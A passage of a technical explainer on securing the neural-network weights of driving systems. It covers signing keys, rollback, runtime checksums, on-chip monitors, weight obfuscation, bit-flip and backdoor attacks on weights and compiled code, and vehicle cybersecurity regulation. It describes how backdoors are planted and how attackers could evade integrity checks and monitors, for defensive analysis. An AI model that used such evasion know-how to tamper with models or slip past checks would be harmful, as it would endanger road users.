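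Provenance has the same weakness one step earlier, because a signature from the original developer doesn't show whether the developer's own training was tampered with. A carmaker can extend the checks to training by also hashing and signing the training pictures, the training program and the starting model. If someone later adds pictures containing the trigger to the approved set, its hash changes. The hash won't reveal pictures an insider added before approval, so a second person has to examine the data before anyone signs it.

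### What a stolen signing key would allow

Carmakers sign over-the-air updates with a private key, and all cars of a type usually check the signature with the same public key. A thief who obtains the private key can sign any weight file, and all of those cars will accept it as the maker's own. The thief could then write a backdoor directly into the finished file without poisoning the training data.

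A thief who has the key also needs control of the update server, or access to each car's storage, to deliver the file. With the key and the server, the thief could send one altered file to every connected car.

Staged release limits the damage from a file that causes noticeable faults. Suppose a maker with a million cars sends each update to 1% of them first, and a bad file causes a noticeable fault in one car in 2,000 per day. The first 10,000 cars then produce five reports a day while the other 990,000 still run the old version. A backdoor that waits for a trigger produces no reports, so it reaches the whole fleet. Someone who controls the server might also skip the stages, unless each car requires proof that its turn has come.

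Key separation can supply that proof. One key signs the weights, and a second, held by other people on other machines, signs permission to install them on certain cars. If each key had a 2% chance of being stolen in a given year and the thefts were independent, the chance of losing both that year would be 0.04%. But an intruder who reaches one key may find the other nearby, so at least one belongs on a device with no network connection. Using separate keys for each type of car also limits the damage. In a fleet of a million cars divided equally among ten types, one stolen key would endanger 100,000 cars instead of all of them. Two signatures don't stop an insider's poisoned model if both signers approve it in good faith.

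**Rollback** returns the cars to an earlier version. Because old files still have valid signatures, an attacker could use the same mechanism to reinstall a version with a known weakness. Cars should therefore refuse any version number lower than the current one. To return from version 12 to the weights of version 11, the maker signs those weights again as version 13.

A thief with the key could number a malicious file 1,000,000, and the cars would then reject the maker's version 13 as out of date. The maker has to replace the stolen key and reset the count in the same message, signed with a different key that it keeps offline for emergencies. If the stolen key could sign that message, the thief could announce a replacement key too. A car without a connection will keep trusting the stolen key until it receives the message.

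Rolling back also requires knowing which version is clean. If the maker trained versions 9 to 12 from a poisoned supernet, rolling back from 12 to 11 keeps the backdoor. The maker's engineers would have to go back to version 8, and they could work that out only from records of which model each version was trained from.

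## Checking weights while the model runs: checksums, obfuscation and built-in monitors

A car that verifies a digital signature usually does so when it installs or loads the weight file. The weights then stay in working memory for the rest of the drive. If a Rowhammer attack flips a bit there ten minutes later, the stored file is still intact and its signature is still valid, so a start-up check cannot reveal the change.

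Error-correcting memory repairs some of these flips but not all, as GPUThor showed. The computer can also check the weights repeatedly while it drives.

### A checksum over eight weights

The simplest such check adds up a group of weights and compares the total with one recorded earlier. Take eight 8-bit weights, starting with the three from the neuron described earlier:

96 − 64 + 32 + 20 − 12 + 5 − 7 + 10 = 80

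Flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128. For example, the flip turns 20 into −108, which lowers the total from 80 to −48 and reveals the change. The same flip turns −12 into 116, which raises the total by 128. If an attacker makes both changes, the total is still 80 and doesn't reveal them.

*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021), an early defence of this kind, reduced each total to two bits so that the reference values for a whole network would fit in the processor's own memory, which Rowhammer cannot reach. The first bit is 1 if the total divided by 256, rounded down, is odd. The second bit follows the same rule, with 128 instead of 256.

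| Change | Total | Two-bit code | Does the code reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 00 | |
| 20 becomes −108 | −48 | 11 | Yes |
| 20 becomes −108, 5 becomes −123 | −176 | 10 | Yes |
| 20 becomes −108, −12 becomes 116 | 80 | 00 | No |
| 96 becomes 32 | 16 | 00 | No |

The last row shows a flip of the second-highest bit, which changes the total by 64. The two-bit code catches such a flip only about half the time. The RADAR team accepted this because the attack they wanted to stop rarely flips that bit. In 100 simulated attacks on each of two image networks, all 1,000 flips in one network and 913 of 1,000 in the other hit the highest bit. An attacker restricted to the second-highest bit needed about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage.

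That reasoning applies to sabotage but not to a backdoor. SOLEFLIP, a backdoor attack on shortened weights, flips a single well-chosen bit, which need not be the highest bit in its weight. RADAR has an optional third code bit, based on the total divided by 64, that catches any single flip in the second-highest position.

### Secret signs, secret groups and hashes

RADAR uses two secrets to make cancelling flips harder to plan. The first is a key that decides which weights the computer adds and which it subtracts. Suppose that it subtracts the third, fifth and sixth weights:

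96 − 64 − 32 + 20 + 12 − 5 − 7 + 10 = 30

The two flips that previously cancelled now both lower the total to −226, and the code changes from 00 to 10. If the key had given 20 and −12 the same sign, the flips would still have cancelled. An attacker who doesn't know the key therefore has about an even chance of escaping detection with one pair of flips, and about one in a thousand with ten pairs in separate groups.

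The second secret is how the weights are grouped. Each group combines weights from distant parts of a layer, so an attacker cannot tell which weights share a total. In a layer of 512 weights divided into groups of 32, two weights chosen at random share a group only 6% of the time.

RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of ten bit flips in ResNet-18, a common image network. One detection is enough to raise an alarm, so very few of these attacks would pass unnoticed. The codes took up 5.6 kilobytes, and in a simulation of a small Arm processor the check added 1.8% to the running time. The paper also reports a figure of less than 1%, but that leaves out the secret grouping. CRC, a standard error-detecting code, added 9.7%.

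A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 gives much stronger protection than any of these totals, because an attacker has no practical way to find a second flip that restores the original value. The reference hash doesn't have to be secret, but the attacker must not be able to overwrite it. The drawback is that hashing takes a lot of computation.

### What a full check costs

The computer has to read every weight to check a whole model. How long that takes depends on the size of the model and the speed of the memory, and on how much of that speed the driving software can spare:

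time between checks = model size / (memory speed × share used for checking)

The table assumes that checking may use 5% of the memory's speed and that the car travels at 27 metres per second. The memory speeds are also assumptions, chosen as plausible for each kind of computer.

| Model | Size | Assumed memory speed | One full read at top speed | Time between checks | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
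| openpilot, standard device, 16-bit | 0.066 GB | 30 GB/s | 2.2 ms | 0.044 s | 1.2 m |
| openpilot, graphics card, 16-bit | 2 GB | 500 GB/s | 4 ms | 0.08 s | 2.2 m |
| Seven billion weights, 8-bit | 7 GB | 200 GB/s | 35 ms | 0.7 s | 19 m |

The assumed memory is too slow for a separate full check of the largest model's weights for every camera image. Running the model on 20 images a second already requires reading its 7 gigabytes of weights 20 times, or 140 gigabytes per second, and the separate check would double that to 280. RADAR avoids the second read by checking the weights as the processor fetches them for use, which also leaves no gap between checks.

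Computing a cryptographic hash may take longer than reading the weights. If one processor core hashes two gigabytes per second (again an assumption), the seven-gigabyte model takes 3.5 seconds, in which the vehicle travels 95 metres. Five cores in parallel would bring the time back to 0.7 seconds.

### Can a flip fall between two checks?

A common objection to periodic checks is that an attacker can flip a bit just after one check and do the damage before the next. Li, Rakin and colleagues say that DeepHammer, an earlier Rowhammer attack on neural networks, showed that attacks during operation can bypass such defences. OneFlip, which also changes weights in working memory, could exploit the same gap between checks.

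The risk depends on the time between checks. With one check a minute, a flip could affect the car for up to 1.6 kilometres before being detected. Checking every 0.7 seconds cuts that distance to at most 19 metres, and about half that on average. In the openpilot simulations, flips that caused steering errors took almost three seconds on average to produce a crash, so the faster check would normally detect the flip first, though the computer would still need time to respond.

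A OneFlip attacker would also have to time the flip carefully. The backdoor does nothing until the camera sees the trigger, and the check would find any flip that took effect more than about 19 metres before the car reads the doctored sign. The attacker couldn't easily hide the change by reversing it, because a weak memory cell usually flips in only one direction. Roy and colleagues also found that hammering often flips other bits, leaving more changes for the check to detect.

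The objection still holds for sign-recognition systems that store a detected sign until the car has passed it. A car that misread a speed limit during those 0.7 seconds might keep following the wrong limit after the computer had repaired the weight, unless the repair also cleared the recently stored signs.

### BARE-AI: measuring what the layers produce

A damaged weight also changes the outputs of the layers that depend on it. *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring these outputs with small counters built into the neural processor, so the computer doesn't have to inspect the weights.

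For each layer, the counters record measurements such as the average output, the spread of the outputs, the share near zero and the difference from a stored profile of the undamaged network. Suppose 60% of a layer's outputs are normally near zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a flipped weight activates many neurons that are usually silent, the figure might drop to 45%, five standard deviations below normal. A tiny neural network on the chip, called PULSE, combines the measurements after each input to estimate whether the model is damaged.

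The counters, PULSE and the stored profile need only a few kilobytes, so they fit in on-chip memory that Rowhammer does not affect. But their settings depend on secure boot. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who defeats secure boot, as the TU Berlin team did on Tesla's computer, could reach the monitor's controls.

How well the method works depends on which bit flips. The table gives results for 32-bit weights.

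| Flipped bit | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Missed flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 95–98% | 2–3% | 1–2% |
| Sign | 90–93% | 5% | 5–7% |
| Mantissa | 70–75% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Missed mantissa flips matter least, since they barely change a weight. The paper also reports 91.3% correct verdicts for one random flip, but the rates in the table would imply about 79% if each of the 32 bits were equally likely to flip.

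The figure of up to 98% comes from attacks that ruin a network, such as one that cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 22%. Rahaman and colleagues did not test a backdoor like OneFlip, which would disturb the monitor's measurements far less. They also tested attackers who knew about the monitor and chose flips to disturb its measurements as little as possible, and PULSE was still right at least 93.8% of the time.

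### False alarms at 20 images a second

A false-alarm rate of 3% sounds low, but a camera that takes 20 images a second would produce a false alarm about every 1.7 seconds:

20 × 0.03 = 0.6 per second

A car could not stop for every alarm, but it could wait for several in a row before stopping. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about twice an hour, and six in a row about once in 19,000 hours. Waiting for six would take only 0.3 seconds. But consecutive camera images look much alike, so an unusual scene that causes one false alarm will probably cause several.

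Rain, darkness or a tunnel might change the layers' outputs as much as a damaged weight does. Rahaman and colleagues leave this question, which may be the most important one for a car, to future work.

The monitor would be more practical as a trigger for an exact check. BARE-AI also estimates which layer is damaged, so the computer could hash that layer alone. If the seven-gigabyte model had 40 layers of equal size, hashing one at two gigabytes per second would take 0.09 seconds, during which the car would travel 2.4 metres. A false alarm would then use a little computing time without stopping the car.

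### Simulated chips and a different detector

The circuits for BARE-AI would take up less than 4% of the neural processor's area and add about 2.5% to its energy use. They would make the network about 10% slower. With only 20 counters, the slowdown would be 6.3%, and PULSE was right 93.6% of the time with that number. The model in the earlier example, which needs 46 of the 50 milliseconds between images, would miss its deadline with the full set of counters but would meet it with 20, taking 48.9 milliseconds.

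Nobody has built this chip. Rahaman and colleagues calculated the overhead with design software and compared it with scaled-up measurements of an older research chip, Eyeriss. They measured detection separately, by imitating the counters in software on an NVIDIA RTX A6000.

The detection rates also come from a large combination of three machine-learning methods, while the overhead figures are for the tiny network that would replace it on the chip. The paper doesn't report how often the tiny network is right. One of the measurements that contributed most to detection was the monitored network's loss, a measure of its error. Calculating the loss normally requires the correct answer, which a car on the road does not have. The real detection rate could therefore be noticeably lower than reported.

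### ObfusBFA: moving the weights

A computer can make the attacker's list of useful bits out of date instead of looking for damage. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) does this by adding random dummy layers and neurons that leave the network's results unchanged. A dummy layer passes on exactly what it receives, and a dummy neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero.

Suppose the eight weights above occupy positions 1 to 8 in memory and the attacker wants to flip a bit of the fourth, which is 20. If the computer puts a dummy neuron with eight zero weights in front of them, they move to positions 9 to 16. The attacker still aims at position 4 and changes a zero in the dummy neuron to −128. The dummy neuron may then produce an output, but the next layer multiplies it by zero, so the network's output stays the same. If the flip lands on a real weight instead, it is effectively random,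 and random flips seldom do much harm.

Yan and colleagues tested three attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer. These are the results for a network that recognises German traffic signs:

| Attack | Bits flipped | Success without the defence | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-BFA | 20 | 100% | 1.8% |
| TBT | 126 | 98.7% | 4.9% |
| TA-LBF | 18 on average | 100% | 2.7% |

The defence was weaker in other tests, and T-BFA still succeeded 21.4% of the time on one network that recognises everyday objects. The researchers also tested an attacker who knows about the dummy parts and flips many bits around each original target. This seldom helped the attacker, though it raised T-BFA's success rate on another network from 10.4% to 22.9%.

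The dummy parts made a small image network 6.6% slower. Yan and colleagues ran the protected models on a server, not a vehicle computer, and did not test OneFlip. Their defence should hinder OneFlip, because that attack depends on flipping one specific bit. It would not stop an attacker who can read the rearranged model from memory, which the stronger attacks on graphics cards could allow.

To limit the value of such knowledge, the team suggests rearranging everything about every ten minutes, which takes less than a second each time. They argue that flipping the bits takes longer than ten minutes, but their own estimates range from dozens of seconds to several hours. At the lower end, an attacker who had learned the new arrangement would have plenty of time to flip the bits before the next one, and a car on a motorway can travel 16 kilometres between rearrangements.

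ObfusBFA only hides the weights, so a bit flip that succeeds raises no alarm. Adding a checksum would detect the flip, provided the computer recalculates the reference values after each rearrangement or leaves the dummy parts out of the total.

### Attacking the program instead of the weights

All the weight checks described so far depend on the program that uses the weights being intact. To make a finished model run faster, many developers use a tool called a compiler to convert it into a standalone program. The program's instructions then include the network's structure, such as the order of the layers and where each one reads and writes its numbers. Those instructions are also kept in working memory, where Rowhammer can change them.

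Chen, Liu and colleagues showed in *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (NDSS security conference, February 2025) that a single flipped bit can ruin such a program. In one of their examples, several parts of the program share the work of a layer, and each first checks whether it has anything to do. The flipped bit makes this check compare the wrong number, so every part skips its work. In another, the flip makes the program save its results two bytes away from the correct address. The next layer then combines the end of one number with the start of the next and gets values as large as 100 million.

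The attacker needs the network's structure but not its weights. The researchers trained ten models with the same structure on made-up data, compiled them and looked for bits that ruined all ten when flipped. About 70% of these bits also ruined the victim's program, compared with about 2% of bits chosen at random. The search took 41 hours on average, but its results apply to any model with that structure.

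Chen and colleagues then used Rowhammer on a desktop processor with a Samsung DDR4 module. They attacked nine compiled image classifiers five times each, and an average of 1.4 bit flips reduced accuracy from between 78% and 99% to about 10%, which is what random guessing among ten categories would achieve. Storing the weights in a shorter format gave almost no protection, because the attack doesn't change the weights. The models classified small pictures, and none drove a vehicle. They also report early signs of the same weakness in programs for ARM processors, which are common in embedded computers.

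A bit flip can also affect many models at once if it hits a shared mathematics library. *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a single flip and reported that it evaded all known defences, because those work on the model rather than the code that runs it. Such bits are rare. When the ObfusBFA team reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in one library, only 85 of the reversals lowered the accuracy of an image network, and another 148 made the program crash or hang.

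A computer can hash program code in the same way as weights, since neither should change during a drive. But an attacker can also target the code that performs the check. If one flipped bit turns "stop if the hashes differ" into "stop if they match", the computer will keep running when the weights or code have been changed. The check is therefore safer on a separate processor with its own memory.

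Where that isn't possible, *BitShield* (2025), a defence from much of the same team as the compiler study, builds the checks into the network's own calculations, so that damaging the checks also disrupts the model. According to Yan and colleagues, it stopped 97.9% of the attacks on a compiled image network and made the network 8.2% slower. ObfusBFA can also move program code by inserting instructions that do nothing. In the same comparison, it stopped all the attacks without slowing the network. BARE-AI might also detect damaged code, because it measures the code's outputs, but its tests covered only changed weights.

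### What the car should do after an alarm

Li, Rakin and colleagues list three possible responses: stop the system from making decisions, fetch a clean copy of the weights or let a second system take over. The times below are for a vehicle running the seven-gigabyte model at 27 metres per second, assuming storage that delivers two gigabytes per second, 40 equal layers and gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared.

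| Response | Time | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to a second computer that is already running | 0.05 s (one image) | 1.4 m |
| Reload one damaged layer | 0.09 s | 2.4 m |
| Hand control to a driver with average reactions | 2.5 s | 68 m |
| Reload the whole model | 3.5 s | 95 m |
| Brake to a stop | 9 s | 122 m |

Reloading the whole model takes longer than the average simulated car took to crash after a steering error, so something else must steer in the meantime. Reloading one layer is fast enough, but only if the check can identify the damaged layer. RADAR offers an even quicker repair, which sets every weight in the damaged group to zero. After ten flips had cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, zeroing the weights restored it to between 61% and 66%, depending on group size. That might do for a few seconds while the clean copy loads, but a car shouldn't keep driving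 with a model that makes noticeably more mistakes than the approved one.

BARE-AI resets suspicious weights to the average of their layer, but the paper reports conflicting results for this repair. For the same image network damaged to 29.3% accuracy, accuracy after the repair is 94.1% in one table and 46.9% in another. Restoring the weights from an exact copy avoids this uncertainty.

The computer has to verify the clean copy's signature before loading it, because if someone has replaced the stored file, a reload would bring the altered weights back. The computer should also load the copy into a different part of memory, because a weak cell that flipped once can flip again.

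Switching to a second computer gives the fastest recovery, and a bit flip in the first computer's memory doesn't affect the second. A second computer offers less protection against a poisoned update or malware that has broken into both machines. In a driver assistance system, the driver is the backup, and the computer could limit steering and acceleration until the driver takes over.

Stopping is the last resort, since a car that brakes on a motorway can cause a crash. Stopping whenever a hash changes also makes an attack easier, because an attacker could strand the car by flipping any bit in any weight, without having to search for a harmful one. A maker could instead have the car repair the first fault while the second computer drives, and stop at the next safe place only if the faults keep returning.

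Before it reloads anything, the computer should save the damaged weights and the time of the alarm, because the copy in working memory may be the only evidence of a Rowhammer attack.

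## The UN vehicle rules on cybersecurity and software updates, and the record of real incidents

Manufacturers largely choose which of these defences to build into a car, but in many countries they cannot sell a new model until a government authority has approved the design, a procedure called type approval. Two UN regulations make security part of type approval. Regulation 155 deals with cyberattacks and Regulation 156 with software updates. Neither mentions neural networks or their weights, so manufacturers have to work out which general provisions cover a weight file.

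### Regulation 155: a managed process and a list of threats

Approval under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) has two stages. The manufacturer first shows that it has a cyber security management system, a set of procedures for finding and treating risks from development until the last car of a type leaves the road. The approval authority certifies this system for at most three years. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer then carries out an "exhaustive risk assessment", reduces the risks it finds and tests the protections. The authority checks the documents and tests a vehicle, concentrating on the risks that the manufacturer rated high. A risk that the manufacturer underrated may therefore receive little outside testing.

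An annex lists threats that every assessment must consider, with a protection for each. Several entries fit the attacks described earlier.

| Attack on the weights | Closest threat in the annex | Protection the annex requires |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the file from a car | Extraction of proprietary software | Access control |
| Extracting the key that decrypts the file | Extraction of cryptographic keys | Secure key storage |
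| Altering an update | Compromised update procedure, or software manipulated beforehand | Secure update procedures |
| Stealing the signing key | Compromise of the software provider's keys | Secure key storage |
| Hiding a backdoor in a supplier's model | Software engineered to enable an attack | Good development practice |
| Changing the stored file | Falsified parameters of key functions | Access control |
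| Attacking from an entertainment app | Corrupted third-party applications | Security assessment and integrity protection |
| Measuring a chip's emissions | Interception of communications | Protection of data sent to or from the vehicle |
| Flipping a bit in working memory | No specific entry | None specified |

The entry on falsified parameters gives brake data and the airbag deployment threshold as examples. Weights that determine when a car brakes have a similar function, though they come from training rather than from an engineer. A manufacturer that reads the entry narrowly still has to consider "any other relevant risk", so it can't ignore the weights just because the annex doesn't name them.

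The annex treats short encryption keys and outdated algorithms as threats, and manufacturers must justify any cryptography that departs from accepted standards. They must also protect confidential data sent to or from the car, which in practice usually means encrypting it. For software stored in the car, the annex requires only access control, so Tesla goes beyond the requirement by encrypting its weights.

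Cars must be able to "detect and prevent cyber-attacks", but the regulation does not require any check of working memory while the car is driving. A manufacturer could meet this general duty with checksums, a monitor or something else.

### Regulation 156: authentic updates and identifiable versions

Weights fit more easily into *UN Regulation No 156* (UNECE, 2021), which took effect on 22 January 2021 and defines software as the part of an electronic control system that consists of "digital data and instruction". Weights are digital data, so a new weight file counts as software even if the program around it stays the same.

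The UN regulation on software updates requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates to "reasonably prevent" invalid ones. It does not specify digital signatures, but they are the usual way to do this. Manufacturers must also protect updates from manipulation before installation begins, and record that each update has passed their own tests.

Manufacturers keep a register of the software versions used in approved systems, with data for checking that each version is intact. The UN accepts both checksums and hashes as this data. A cryptographic hash would be far more useful to a crash investigator comparing a car's weight file with the approved one, because an attacker can make changes that cancel out in a simple checksum.

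The regulation also provides for a software identification number, which an inspector can read through the car's diagnostic port. The number is a label for the version the car is supposed to contain, so it doesn't change when someone alters a weight. Manufacturers must protect the number from unauthorised changes and have a way to check that the installed versions match it.

GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports in *UN R156* (2025) that a revision proposed in August 2025 updates the rules on these numbers. It also reports that the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes both regulations, adopted the revision by 42 votes to none.

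If an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. A poisoned model that installs correctly would not trigger this protection.

### Where the rules apply

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156* lists 61 parties to the regulation. A country that applies a UN vehicle regulation accepts approvals granted under it, but decides separately whether to make it compulsory at home. The EU has made both the cybersecurity and software update regulations compulsory. The table is based on VCA's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide by the UK's approval authority.

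| EU vehicles | Regulation 155 | Regulation 156 |
|---|---|---|
| New types | 6 July 2022 | 6 July 2022 if later updates affect approved characteristics; otherwise 7 July 2024 |
| New vehicles of existing types | 7 July 2024 | 7 July 2026 if later updates affect approved characteristics; 7 July 2029 for vehicles completed in several stages |
| New types made in small numbers | 6 July 2024 | 7 July 2024 |
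| Existing types made in small numbers | 7 July 2026 | 7 July 2026 |

*UN R155 compliance*, a page by the vehicle security vendor VicOne, gives 1 June 2026 as the date the regulation starts to apply to new vehicle types in Great Britain.

Both regulations cover cars, buses, goods vehicles and trailers, but Regulation 155 applies only to those with at least one electronic control unit, and Regulation 156 only to those that permit software updates. Regulation 155 now also covers motorcycles and other light vehicles, although the only ones the VCA's guide lists are still quads with a high level of automation. Regulation 156 excludes these light vehicles but includes tractors and farm machinery, so a self-driving tractor is subject to the rules on updates but not those on cyberattacks.

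Neither regulation covers drones or warehouse robots. The regulations also do not cover an owner who installs a comma.ai device and loads a stranger's model, because the duties apply to the vehicle manufacturer.

According to the VCA, only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain approval under Regulation 155, and it must pass security requirements on to its suppliers. A carmaker that buys a driving model has to answer to the authority for a backdoor it did not create, so it would need a contract that gives it enough information about how the model was trained.

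Germany reported a case in which one authority had certified the management system and another had approved the vehicle, which made it harder to assess the vehicle and enforce the rules. It proposed that one authority do both, but the UK objected that this would have major consequences for manufacturers that work with several authorities, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### The United States and China

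The United States has no type approval for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and require a recall if a defect appears later. None of those standards sets cybersecurity requirements, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary. A carmaker could sell a vehicle without showing regulators how it protects the weights, though it would have to recall the vehicle if weak protection amounted to a safety defect.

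China requires prior approval of vehicles. Its mandatory standards GB 44495, on vehicle cybersecurity, and GB 44496, on software updates, have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 1 January 2028. They address much the same subjects as the UN regulations, but GB 44495 places more emphasis on specific technical requirements and the tests that verify them. To check the protection of a weight file, a laboratory might therefore try to install an altered update as well as read the manufacturer's description of its defences.

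### What the technical standards add

The UN regulations leave much of the method to the manufacturer. Manufacturers can use the method in ISO/SAE 21434, the international standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering. The VCA says the standard's requirements closely match those of Regulation 155. Under the standard, engineers list what needs protection, work out how someone could attack it, and rate each attack by how much harm it could do and how easy it would be. The rating for ease can take into account the time, expertise, knowledge of the system, access and equipment an attacker would need.

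An engineer applying this method to a weight file would identify at least two risks: theft, which harms the manufacturer financially, and tampering, which can injure people. The voltage glitch on Tesla's computer exposed the key to the weights with cheap tools, but it required physical access and expert work. The engineer might therefore rate theft as fairly likely and remote tampering as unlikely.

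ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, errors in a model's outputs, design measures that contain such errors, and the evidence that a system is safe enough. It mainly concerns failures not caused by an attacker, so it complements ISO/SAE 21434. A team following both could use ISO/PAS 8800 to test how a car behaves with damaged weights and ISO/SAE 21434 to consider who might damage them. Both are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them.

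### How the EU AI Act treats vehicles

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering the problem explicitly than either UN regulation. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. The measures must address, where appropriate, the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components, which would include a supernet like the one in VillainNet.

However, Article 15 does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles. The Act lists the EU's vehicle approval laws separately, and only a few of its provisions apply to them. When the European Commission writes new technical rules under those laws, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Until it does so, a carmaker cannot fail type approval for breaching Article 15 itself.

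### New UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted its first international regulation for vehicles that drive without a human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers need a safety management system and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The rules cover cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

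This regulation, number 185, did not become law when the forum adopted it. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation at the same session. Countries outside the European approval system, including the United States, take part in such agreements, but each has to write the result into its own law. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes the regulation's requirements as tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after the vehicles go on sale. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the two texts "the beginning of an evolving regulatory framework".

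A safety case could fill part of the gap left by Regulation 155. An authority could ask what the vehicle does when a weight changes during a drive, and whether the backup works without the damaged model. The answer would have to cover accidental bit flips as well as attacks.

### An altered update file

The UN regulations deal best with an attacker who intercepts a driving model on its way to a car and changes its weights after the manufacturer has signed it. Regulation 156 requires protection against invalid updates, and the annex to Regulation 155 lists this attack. If the car checks the signature properly, it rejects the altered file.

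If an insider poisons the model before it is signed, the car accepts it. The annex covers this threat under software manipulated while the update process remains intact. The protection it lists, secure update procedures, cannot reveal a backdoor already in the approved file. The manufacturer's tests may also miss it, and the version register will then hold the poisoned file's hash as the correct one. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, warns in a draft advisory on products in general that build systems and update services are "attractive targets".

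Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer that discovers such an attack to respond within a "reasonable timeframe", but sets no number of days. The manufacturer must also tell the authority, at least in its yearly report. If the manufacturer's response is inadequate, the authority may withdraw the certificate for the manufacturer's management system, and the manufacturer can then lose its vehicle approvals.

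### A bit changed after start-up

A Rowhammer attack could flip one bit in working memory after the car has installed the correct file and started normally. The protections in Regulation 156 would not detect this change, because no update has taken place.

Regulation 155 applies, but less directly. The manufacturer should have considered Rowhammer as a relevant risk beyond those listed in the annex, and had to provide a suitable defence if it judged the risk serious. An authority that knows about Rowhammer could question an assessment that left it out, but the omission might go unnoticed if the authority works mainly from the annex.

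The regulation also requires manufacturers to provide data for analysing attempted or successful attacks. In this example, the useful data would be the damaged weights and the memory error log. An ordinary event log might record only that the car steered sharply.

The rules that apply to a flipped bit depend on what caused the flip. Regulation 155 deals with cyber threats, so a flip caused by cosmic radiation falls under functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with faults and breakdowns. The manufacturer may be unable to tell afterwards whether a flip was an attack or a random fault. If it records an attack as a random fault, the attack will not appear in its yearly report.

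### The record of real incidents

None of the studies or press reports on the cases above describes a confirmed malicious attack on the weights of a vehicle in use. The TU Berlin team extracted Tesla's key in a laboratory, and the openpilot crashes took place in a simulator. This finding is based on research papers, official rules and news coverage. Regulators' recall and investigation files, public incident databases and MITRE ATLAS (a catalogue of attacks on AI systems) were not searched and could contain such a case.

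Zhao and colleagues, who simulated the openpilot crashes, appear to claim otherwise, writing that the effects of bit flips have "already been implicated in real-world incidents". Of the three works they cite, two are laboratory studies described earlier, *One-Bit Flip Is All You Need* and *GPUHammer*, and neither involved a vehicle.

The third is a 2013 news article about a lawsuit against Toyota. A Camry had accelerated out of control in Oklahoma in 2007, killing a passenger and injuring the driver, and a jury held Toyota liable. An expert for the plaintiffs testified that a single flipped bit could stop a task in the throttle software and leave the throttle open. He showed that this could happen, but nobody recovered a flipped bit from the crashed car. The software had no neural network, and nobody alleged an attack.

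The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has occurred. Copying a file or flipping a bit in working memory leaves little trace, and crash investigators may never check the weights against an approved hash.

Existing reporting duties can still leave tampering with weights out of the public record. Manufacturers send their yearly reports under Regulation 155 to an approval authority or its testing service, and the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish them. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance to NHTSA, which publishes data from the reports. These reports describe the crash, and a company that never checked the weights would not know to report that someone had altered them.

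A simple calculation shows how much depends on detection. If each attack independently has probability p of becoming public, the chance that n attacks produce no public report is (1 − p)ⁿ. For ten attacks:

If 5% become public: 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If 50% become public: 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

Nobody knows the true probability, and it must vary with the kind of attack. Sabotage that made thousands of cars swerve on the same day would be very hard to hide, so the lack of reports is fairly good evidence that it has not happened. The lack of reports is almost no evidence about whether someone has secretly copied a carmaker's model.
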